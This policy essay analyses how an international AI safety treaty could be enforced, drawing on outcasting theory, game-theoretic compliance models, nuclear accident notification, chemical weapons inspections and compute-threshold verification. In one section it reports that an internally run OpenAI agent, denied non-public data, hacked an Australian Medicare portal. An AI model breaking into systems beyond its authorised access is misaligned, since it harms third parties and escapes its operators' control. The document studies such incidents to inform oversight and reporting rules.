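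The other error is to treat a state's treaty obligation, which depends on its consent, like a company's duty under national law. States can refuse to join a treaty and can leave many treaties by giving notice, but developers in New York can do neither with the RAISE Act. This difference is easy to miss because the wording of the duties may be identical, and designers who miss it tend to write strict duties first and think about membership later. But the strictness of a duty affects which states accept it. If a 72-hour reporting deadline kept the United States and China out while a 15-day deadline brought them in, the looser rule would probably produce more useful reports.

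### An accord without enforcement

Some national regimes lack the later links too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this.

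The accord therefore has several rules of conduct and a partial system for finding violations. That system is weak because each company hires its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not name a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The auditor reports to the company's own board. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* explains that the accord creates no offence or financial penalty and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model.

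The US government could have compelled all six companies, as it had shown in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. It asked for their consent instead, so the accord is built more like a treaty than like the RAISE Act. The accord leaves open turning its steps into law "over time". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. These deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice but add no penalty for breaking it.

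In New York, large developers write their own safety frameworks, much as the accord's signatories design their own controls, but a developer that breaks its framework can face the same fines as one that hides an incident. Congress could similarly allow fines for companies that break the accord, without changing what they promised.

Existing law may already supply part of the chain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct (Holland & Knight, *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*). It has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a company advertised outside audits that it never held, the FTC might be able to treat this as deceiving customers. A government that broke the same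 promise to other governments would face no such agency.

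## Replacing the state's punishments with exclusion

Treaty enforcement usually fails at the steps that need officers who can seize a government's money or close its laboratories. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that a legal system can work without such officers. In their view, it can leave enforcement to outsiders, who can punish an offender by withholding the benefits of cooperation. They are answering sceptics who think a legal system must enforce its rules through its own officials, and that those officials must be able to use force.

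Their historical examples are medieval Iceland and the Catholic Church. Iceland had laws and an assembly but no police, so ordinary Icelanders had to act against an outlaw themselves. They were forbidden to shelter him and could kill him with impunity, as Kleinfeld (2011) points out in *Enforcement and the Concept of Law*, a response to the article. Iceland is therefore better evidence that outsiders can enforce law than that law can do without violence. The Church is a better example of law without violence. It could bar an offender from the sacraments, and in serious cases it forbade other Catholics to talk, eat or do business with him.

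International bodies use both of the Church's methods. The World Health Organization's own assembly can take away the vote of a country that does not pay its dues. More often the member states do the excluding, and Hathaway and Shapiro consider this the main way of enforcing international law.

*Hathaway and Shapiro Respond Part II* (2011) limits the term "outcasting" to the exclusion of states that have broken the rules, so shunning a state out of prejudice does not count. Kleinfeld would add that a legal rule must authorise the exclusion. If President Nixon had defied the Supreme Court over the Watergate tapes, public scorn might have hurt him badly, but it would not have been legal enforcement. This matters to treaty drafters because, if the text does not state who may exclude a violator and from what, the punishment depends on how other governments feel at the time.

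### Five design choices

In 1978 an American airline was flying passengers to London and moving them to a smaller plane for Paris. France thought the change of planes broke its air services agreement with the United States, and sent one of the flights back to London without letting anyone off. The United States then ordered French airlines to file their flight schedules with its regulator. The two governments soon agreed to arbitration, and the United States withdrew the order.

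Hathaway and Shapiro would call the American response simple outcasting. The injured state acted alone, without an order or a court ruling, and withdrew roughly the same kind and amount of benefit as it had lost. They identify five choices that a regime can make differently when this simple form would fail:

- *Permissive or mandatory.* Cutting off a state also hurts those who cut it off, so each may leave the job to the others. A regime can respond by obliging its members to take part.
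- *Adjudicated or not.* Exclusion can also be too tempting. Manufacturers who compete with imports will welcome a tariff on almost any pretext. A ruling by an authoritative body confirms that a violation took place and slows down the cycle of retaliation.
- *In kind or not.* A state can answer a tariff with a tariff, but it would be absurd to answer torture with torture. The European Convention on Human Rights instead relies, in the last resort, on expulsion from the Council of Europe.
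- *Proportional or not.* If the punishment must match the harm, the punishers have less to gain from inventing violations. Without this limit they can press harder.
- *Injured parties only or third parties too.* One victim may be too small to matter to the offender, in which case the regime can bring in states that suffered no harm.

As with the human rights convention, countries could not sensibly respond to a violation of an AI safety treaty by violating it themselves. If one country released a dangerous model, the other parties would have to withdraw something such as trade rather than release dangerous models of their own.

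Three regimes show how the choices combine:

| | World Trade Organization | Montreal Protocol | Sanctions on Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must states take part? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who rules first? | The Dispute Settlement Body | The parties, meeting together | The UN Security Council |
| What do they withdraw? | Trade concessions, for a breach of trade rules | Trade in the controlled chemicals, for making or using too much of them | Air links, arms sales and diplomatic contacts, for supporting terrorism |
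| Must the punishment match the harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Who may punish? | The injured state | All parties | All UN members |

Under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a state can complain to the Dispute Settlement Body if it believes another has broken a trade agreement. If it wins and the loser does not change its behaviour, the winner may raise trade barriers against the loser, up to an approved amount. The WTO itself does not punish anyone. In the earlier system, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either side could veto a ruling, and members used sanctions only once, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). The WTO made approval automatic unless every member objected. But in December 2019 its appeals body no longer had enough judges to hear cases, because the United States had blocked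 new appointments, and a losing state could then stall a ruling by appealing.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Because the ozone layer protects every country, whether or not it has signed, the drafters had to create a separate benefit that the parties could withhold. Parties may trade the controlled chemicals with each other but not with outsiders, and they can suspend the trading rights of a party that breaks the rules, so states have a reason both to join and to comply.

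In March 1992 the Security Council ordered all states to restrict flights, arms sales and diplomatic contacts with Libya, which was suspected of involvement in bombing two airliners, one over Lockerbie, Scotland, and one over Niger. Sanctions by the victims' countries alone would probably have put little pressure on Libya. The Council was still demanding that Libya hand over two suspects in August 1998, more than six years after it ordered the sanctions. Libya later handed them over for trial, and the Council lifted the sanctions in 2003. Hathaway and Shapiro credit the result to mandatory participation. Mandatory sanctions also require more agreement at the start than voluntary ones. The Council's arms embargo on South Africa was voluntary for fourteen years before it became mandatory in 1977.

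Five choices with two options each allow 32 possible designs, and Hathaway and Shapiro found examples of only eight. They found no regime that obliges the injured state alone to retaliate, presumably because an injured state seldom needs to be told to. Third parties hardly ever punish without a ruling, because sanctions by states that suffered no harm can spread quickly and wreck the cooperation they were supposed to protect. The exception is the treaty on trade in endangered species, under which each country turns back animals and plants that arrive without the right papers. That standard is clear enough to apply without a court. Third parties could enforce an AI treaty in the same way only if a customs officer could verify compliance by checking a document.

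Hathaway and Shapiro did not search exhaustively, so some of the other 24 designs may exist. Their count also does not show which designs work. Kleinfeld observes that the article identifies a mechanism that international law could use but does not show that it works.

### Three limits and the critics

Exclusion works only on a state that has something to lose. Hathaway and Shapiro's example is Burma under its military government, which was already so isolated that other countries had little left to withdraw. In their original account, a legal regime can take away only the benefits it has created. Under that account, a new AI treaty would have little to withhold in its early years, because it would have created few benefits. But Maduro (2011), in *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting*, argues that exclusion works because states already depend on each other. If he is right,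 the parties to an AI treaty could restrict trade that existed before it, as schemes for conditional market access would. Hathaway and Shapiro largely agree with him about interdependence, although they attribute much of it to international law itself.

Exclusion also favours the powerful. Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on internet gambling, and the arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year, but by 2011 it had not done so. The amount was a fraction of what Antigua had asked for, and the United States supplied 58 percent of Antigua's imports and bought 23.5 percent of its exports.

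In *Gary Bass Responds to Hathaway and Shapiro on Outcasting* (2011), Bass asks how the theory would apply to China, which depends on the world economy but is too strong to be an easy target. Hathaway and Shapiro concede in their reply, *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond* (2011), that no country could cut itself off from China without severely harming itself, and that China can rescue other outcasts, as it did when it kept doing business with Zimbabwe and North Korea. This is probably the most serious limit on outcasting for AI, since an agreement would need to restrain the United States and China above all.

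Maduro objects that people would hate to live under a government that enforced its laws as unevenly and unpredictably as outcasting, or exclusion, enforces international law. *Hathaway and Shapiro Closing Post* (2011) replies that some outcasting is predictable, such as trade sanctions for breaches of trade rules. But it accepts that a system that relies on states to enforce the law depends on what those states choose to do.

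The third limit is that exclusion is nonviolent. Under the treaty on pollution from ships, a port can forbid a substandard tanker to sail, but if the crew sails anyway, somebody has to stop the ship by force. Exclusion works without force when the benefit depends entirely on what the excluders do, as in a boycott. In the case of AI, other countries can refuse to sell a state advanced chips, but refusing does not stop a training run on chips the state already owns.

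Besson, in *International Legality*, questions the theory's scope, arguing that states are unlike the individuals whom Icelanders and the Church cast out, because a state acts on behalf of a population whose interests it ought to serve. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that domestic and international law have important features in common. Besson's point is a good reason to worry about who suffers from sanctions, but the theory can do without the Icelandic example, because the WTO and the Montreal Protocol are arrangements between states.

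Spiro (2011), in *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting*, doubts that a theory built around states and treaties can cover individuals, private bodies and informal standards. This objection is weaker for frontier AI than it might be in other fields, because every developer already has a government that can compel it. *The role of outcasting in the world order* (2018) argues that outcasting is an old practice, long known as reprisals or self-help, and needs international control.

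### How heavy the exclusion must be

A small model makes the requirements more precise. Suppose a state gets a payoff of R in each year it complies with an agreement and T in each year it cheats. Each year it cheats, the other states detect it with probability p. If they do, they exclude it permanently, starting the following year, and its payoff falls to P a year. Cheating is tempting and exclusion hurts, so T > R > P. The state values a payoff next year at only a fraction d, the discount factor, of the same payoff now.

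Complying forever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). Call the value of cheating until caught V. The cheat earns T this year, and next year it is either excluded or still cheating:

V = T + d·[p·P/(1−d) + (1−p)·V]

Complying pays if R/(1−d) is at least as large as V. Solving for V and rearranging gives

**d·p·(R−P) ≥ (T−R)·(1−d)**

The left side grows with the chance of detection and the yearly loss from exclusion. The right side grows with the extra profit from cheating and the state's impatience.

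If R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the condition becomes 1.8p ≥ 0.2, so complying is worthwhile if p, the chance of detection each year, is at least one in nine. The threshold is this low because a state that doesn't comply would gain only 2 a year until it was caught and then lose 2 a year for good.

Now suppose that cheating is worth far more, with T = 23. A government might see a secret lead in AI this way. The condition becomes 1.8p ≥ 2, which would require a p of 1.11. Probabilities stop at 1, so even perfect inspection would fail, and the parties would have to make exclusion heavier. Solving for P gives

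P ≤ 3 − 2/(0.9p)

If detection is certain, P has to fall only from 1 to about 0.78. If the chance of detection is one half, P must be about −1.4, and if it is one in nine, P must be −17. In the last case the state has to lose 20 a year from exclusion instead of 2, because the gain from cheating has grown tenfold and, at the same chance of detection, the penalty has to grow with it. An agreement whose own benefits are worth only a few units a year could not impose such a loss, so its members would have to withdraw other things the state values.

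The same inequality shows the limits of exclusion. Burma had almost nothing to lose, so R−P was close to zero and even certain detection would not have been enough. A friendly power that replaces lost trade raises P. If it raised P from 1 to 2.5 in the first example, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 0.11 to 0.44. Impatience also makes exclusion less effective. With d = 0.5, the state in the first example would comply only if detection were certain. A government that expected the AI race to be decided within a few years might be this impatient, because it would give little weight to what happened afterwards.

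In practice, p also has to include the chance that the other states act on a violation they detect. If they detect a violation with probability 0.2 but exclude the violator in only half of those cases, p is 0.1, and the state in the first example cheats. A violator as important as China or the United States could reasonably hope that the others would not exclude it.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

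The economist Scott Barrett studied when states would carry out such punishments. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), he calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving or cheating, and the others would still want to impose the punishment once a member had done so.

In a model with ten identical states, restraint, such as forgoing a polluting technology, lowers a state's payoff by 1 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 0.35. A state that acts alone loses 0.65, so none will. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 10 × 0.35 − 1 = 2.5, but this outcome is not stable because any one state could gain another 0.65 by abandoning restraint while the others continued.

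Two members would each get 2 × 0.35 − 1 = −0.3 and would do better to abandon restraint. Three would each get 0.05. If one of the three left, the remaining two would abandon restraint and everyone would get nothing, so nobody leaves. With four members each gets 0.4, but a member that left would get 1.05, because the other three would carry on without it. The stable coalition therefore has three members. In Barrett's model, when a state's restraint benefits every state equally, the stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit to each state, here 1/0.35 ≈ 2.86. The seven outsiders get 1.05 each while the members get 0.05 each, and the world gains 7.5 out of a possible 25.

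Repeating the game does not raise the limit of three states if the threatened punishment must be believable. States could threaten to end all cooperation forever after a single violation, and if they were patient enough, this would deter cheating among any number of them. But after a violation, they would all gain by forgiving it and resuming cooperation, so the threat is not believable. Barrett considers a milder punishment in which the offender makes amends by restraining itself for a period while the others take a break from restraint. Among three states, the two punishers each get 0.35 during the break, compared with 0.05 if they forgive at once, so they punish. Among four, each punisher gets 0.35 from punishing and 0.4 from forgiving, so they forgive.

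Larger coalitions are possible mainly where they achieve little. If one state's restraint gave each state only 0.105, the stable coalition would include all ten states, since 1/0.105 is about 9.5. Each would gain just 0.05. Barrett concludes that international cooperation is weakest where states have the most to gain from it.

Trade bans can change this. Suppose each member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.1 without affecting the member's own. A member that left a coalition of eight would then face seven bans. It would get 7 × 0.35 − 0.7 = 1.75 outside, compared with 8 × 0.35 − 1 = 1.8 inside, so it stays. The remaining two states also do better by joining. In a coalition of four, however, a member would still gain by leaving, because three bans would lower its payoff too little. The treaty therefore needs enough members for the bans to deter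 them from leaving, and its drafters could provide that it takes effect only once eight states have ratified it.

The assumption that bans do not harm the members is optimistic. If a ban also harms them, they may drop it when a large state stays out, and potential members will expect this. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions deterred free riding, and he contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no such mechanism. But the ozone problem was unusually easy. He notes that the benefits of banning ozone-depleting chemicals were so large that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The harder task was to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to states outside the treaty. Countries that were giving up the chemicals anyway probably lost little by refusing to trade in them, but a chip-exporting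 country would lose a lot by refusing to sell to a large customer.

Enlarging a coalition doesn't always make it more effective, either. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds ordinary trade in fuel and consumer goods to a similar model and finds that stable agreements can become much larger without necessarily cutting emissions more.

Real treaties have many more members than Barrett's coalition of three. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that environmental agreements have 25 members on average. Either states cooperate better than the model predicts, or many of these agreements require little of them.

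### What a high rate of compliance shows

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that states comply with most of their treaties even though sanctions are rare. They argued that violations usually come from unclear wording, a lack of money or staff, or social and economic changes that a government cannot control, so a state in breach needs consultation and help more than punishment. They also thought sanctions were costly and of doubtful legitimacy, since only major powers could impose them alone. But they expected openness to deter deliberate cheating, because a government that expects to be found out has less to gain.

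Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply with treaties but doubt this shows that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties and may avoid those they would be tempted to break.

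Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each must threaten to end cooperation for two periods if the other cheats. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, and even a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but the reason for the pattern is more general. In their model, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts deepen.

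They also show that a fair punishment may be too weak to deter cheating. Deterrence requires the violator to lose at least as much as it gained, which may be more than the victim lost. A rule like the WTO's, which ties retaliation to the injured state's loss, can therefore fail even when everyone applies it properly.

Their historical evidence is mixed. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, fits their theory because it would have let nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 percent, so complying would have been easy. Trade fits too, since the deeper commitments of the WTO came with stronger enforcement. They also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized cuts that countries were already prepared to make. Some violations look deliberate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20 percent larger than it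 had announced, which unclear wording is unlikely to explain.

The START agreement is harder for them to explain, because it cut the nuclear warheads it covered by 40 percent without strong enforcement. They suggest that it demanded less than it seems to, because the Soviet political system was disappearing. That may be true, but one could say the same of almost any demanding treaty that states keep without sanctions, because nobody can observe what those states would have done without the treaty.

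Barrett thinks both sides blur the difference between keeping a treaty and joining one. To test whether this matters, he assumed that states always keep the treaties they sign, as the Chayeses might hope. Even then, only three of the ten states in the example above join, because no norm obliges the other seven to. He also found that a threat strong enough to keep members from leaving is strong enough to keep them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. But he assumes that states can see what the others do. A state that trains a dangerous model in secret keeps the benefits of membership until someone notices, so secret cheating can be more attractive than leaving openly.

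### Which treaties worked

The largest attempt to settle such questions with data is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022). Steven Hoffman describes the search in Democracy Without Borders. His team went through 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties in numbers. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

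The studies covered six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea, security, and trade and finance. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary from Hoffman's research group, reports that among the design features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, had the potential to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness.

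These results support Downs and colleagues more than the Chayeses. They also fit the theory of outcasting, because members of a trade agreement can easily withdraw its benefits from each other. But the researchers also found evidence that successful treaties worked through socialisation and shared norms rather than slower legal processes, which partly supports the Chayeses.

Comparing treaties with and without sanctions can mislead because governments decide which treaties get sanctions, and they may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply. Adding a sanctions clause to an AI treaty might then achieve less than the averages suggest, or it might keep the most important states from signing.

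The result for transparency also does not mean that an AI treaty could do without inspections, because the compliance inequality multiplies the chance of detection by the loss from exclusion. If either is zero, increasing the other will not change a state's behaviour.

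## Reporting duties and inspection across borders

To catch violations within a country, officials can require companies to file routine disclosures and report accidents, and can enter premises with a warrant. Between states, each of these powers needs a substitute. Governments may share routine information if the others do the same, and they are more likely to be truthful if records held by others could expose a lie. They have some reason to report an accident if they want to hear about accidents elsewhere, or if they expect other countries to notice anyway. Instead of being subject to warrants, states consent to inspections in advance, usually in return for inspections of the other parties.

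### Routine disclosure

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their relevant plants and stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW also collects trade figures for listed chemicals from both importing and exporting countries, so a government that wants to hide a purchase needs the seller's government to hide it too.

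A similar check could work for advanced AI chips, because very few companies make them. Suppose an exporting country reports shipping 500,000 chips to a country that declares only 400,000. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as resale, but inspectors would know what to ask about. Outsiders can already do some of this without legal powers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

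This method does not work for what happens inside a developer's computers. If a government declares that a model passed its safety tests, no buyer or seller has records that could contradict it. Someone would have to repeat the tests or examine the model, which requires access.

### The duty to warn after a nuclear accident

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

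The duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. The state responsible for the facility must then "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. The first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Further details follow as they become available, including the probable cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, and any protective measures. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily.

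The convention sets no penalty for failing to warn other states. A state that should have received a warning can ask for consultations and, if they fail, take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless either state opted out of those procedures. The state where the accident happened is also the first to judge whether the release could matter to other states.

Governments have reason to report a large radiation release mainly because radiation crosses borders and other countries can detect it. A government that hides one will probably be found out within days, as the Soviet Union was before the convention existed. The convention makes the warning faster and more useful, but much of the pressure to comply comes from the risk of detection. An AI incident may not leave a trace that other countries can detect.

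### The OpenAI agent in Australia

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own. OpenAI was running this one internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

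OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach, he said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

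Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that 84 days passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI knew about the break-in by 12 August, 29 days before it sent the email. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, counted from 12 August, would have required a warning by 15 August, 26 days sooner. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the 55 days before 12 August.

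No law seems to have required the email. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. New York's Act was not yet in force, and its definition of a critical safety incident probably would not have covered a break-in whose direct effects Albanese later called minor. Even if the Act had applied, the report would have gone to an office in New York. National reporting laws generally require companies to report to their home regulator, though the victim may be abroad.

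A treaty could close this gap by requiring notice to the affected country, as the nuclear convention does. As with other reports, it would be safer to place the duty on developers, who would notify foreign victims directly and send a copy to their own regulator.

Two other features of the nuclear convention would have helped here. It requires each party to name a contact point that is available at all times, so that warnings do not wait in a public inbox. It also separates the first notice from the full account. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, telling the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Neither feature needs an enforcer, because governments gain nothing from being hard to warn.

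OpenAI's voluntary system shows how a company may set its own priorities. Six days after emailing Services Australia, it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include the Australian breach. Tom's Hardware explains that cases involving third parties go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. There are good reasons not to publicise a website's security flaw before its owner has fixed it, but they do not justify a delay in telling the owner.

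In November Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose large penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. The recommendation his government accepted says only that it should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). An Australian law could put pressure on OpenAI as long as the company wants to do business there, but it would be much less useful against a foreign government's own agent.

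### Three plans for sharing warnings

In the autumn of 2026, governments, companies and scientists put forward three arrangements. At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reports in *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it.

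On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a broader arrangement. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, an international body would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually be public. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. His argument is a reason to doubt the more alarming interpretations of the incidents, but a registry would still be useful because other developers can learn from engineering failures too.

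On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories promised to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. The United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary attended the meeting.

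| Arrangement | What triggers a warning | Who receives it | What follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | States that may be affected and the IAEA | Consultations, then arbitration or a court unless a party opted out |
| US-China channel | "Incidents", without a public definition | The other government | Nothing announced |
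| Scientists' registry | Significant security incidents | An international body and, eventually, the public | For governments to decide |
| Paris Call | Serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible loss of control | Still open, pending study of a mechanism | No sanction |

The US-China channel includes the right countries and may work for incidents that could be mistaken for attacks. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American power grid, Beijing would have a strong reason to tell Washington quickly. Beijing would have much less reason to report an incident that the Americans were unlikely to notice. A registry would be more useful for such incidents, but developers will send it fewer embarrassing reports if they expect immediate publicity or lawsuits. A period of confidentiality may therefore be justified despite its drawbacks.

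### Inspection by consent

A state usually consents to inspection in advance, when it joins a treaty that lists what inspectors may see and how much notice they must give. If the government later turns inspectors away, they cannot force their way in. But the refusal breaks a specific promise, so other states can respond to it without proving what was inside.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites and for *challenge inspections*. Any member that suspects a violation can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, so a few allies of the accused state cannot block it. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it can negotiate what the inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

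In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes short-notice AI inspections modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, but notes that no state has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. A state that requests one may have to reveal how it got its information, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand for an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection could still deter violations, since a potential cheat cannot be sure that nobody will use it. But a cheat that has seen the right go unused for decades may heavily discount that risk. The chance of detection in the compliance inequality therefore has to account for the chance that a state requests an inspection.

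Copying the procedure for AI would also cause practical problems. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the site. Chemicals can leave traces for much longer, and a hall full of chips would be difficult to empty in that time, but an operator could stop a training run and delete its files in minutes. The convention also lets the inspected state log off computer systems to protect confidential information. This is sensible for a chemical plant, but in a data centre the computers may contain all the evidence. An AI treaty would need continuous records that the operator cannot alter, or inspectors who are already on site.

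### Three tasks in verifying limits on computing

Many proposed AI treaties would rely on chips because developers need large numbers of them and chips are easier to count than ideas. Such a treaty sets a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which it forbids training or puts it under supervision. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing the threshold into three tasks:

- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** New chips must go only to monitored facilities. This is feasible at present because production is so concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In the worst case, governments could halt production.
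- **Detecting hidden capacity.** The parties must find chips that already exist outside the monitored facilities.
- **Preventing escape from control.** Monitored facilities must not break the rules. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. If doubts remain, they could have the facility shut down.

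Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what threshold each policy stops working, and call this its *enforcement breaking point*. Detection of hidden computing capacity is the first to fail. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that satellites can usually pick out. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

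The figure of 10,000 rests on one open-source analysis, in which a satellite image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after someone found a violation. A treaty would have to cover both, and no technical method can make a government act on what inspectors find.

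### How a compute threshold ages

California uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as New York. The threshold is convenient because a developer knows in advance whether a model will exceed it. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied model by model would miss them. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so a foreign government relying on those estimates might not know which models exceeded the threshold.

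Thresholds age because developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today, and that an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. Ten thousand chips then do 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and need

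10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 289 days. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, the number of chips that can do the job in the same 289 days falls just as fast:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 289-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,667 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 278 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 46 |

After three years, a treaty that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would permit training runs 216 times larger than the dangerous ability required. If the parties lowered the threshold to keep up, they would have to find groups of 46 chips, which would fit in half a container. The treaty would become either too loose or impossible to verify. Better chips would speed this up. It could also be slower because, as Scher points out, some algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so someone with 46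 chips might not get the full sixfold gain.

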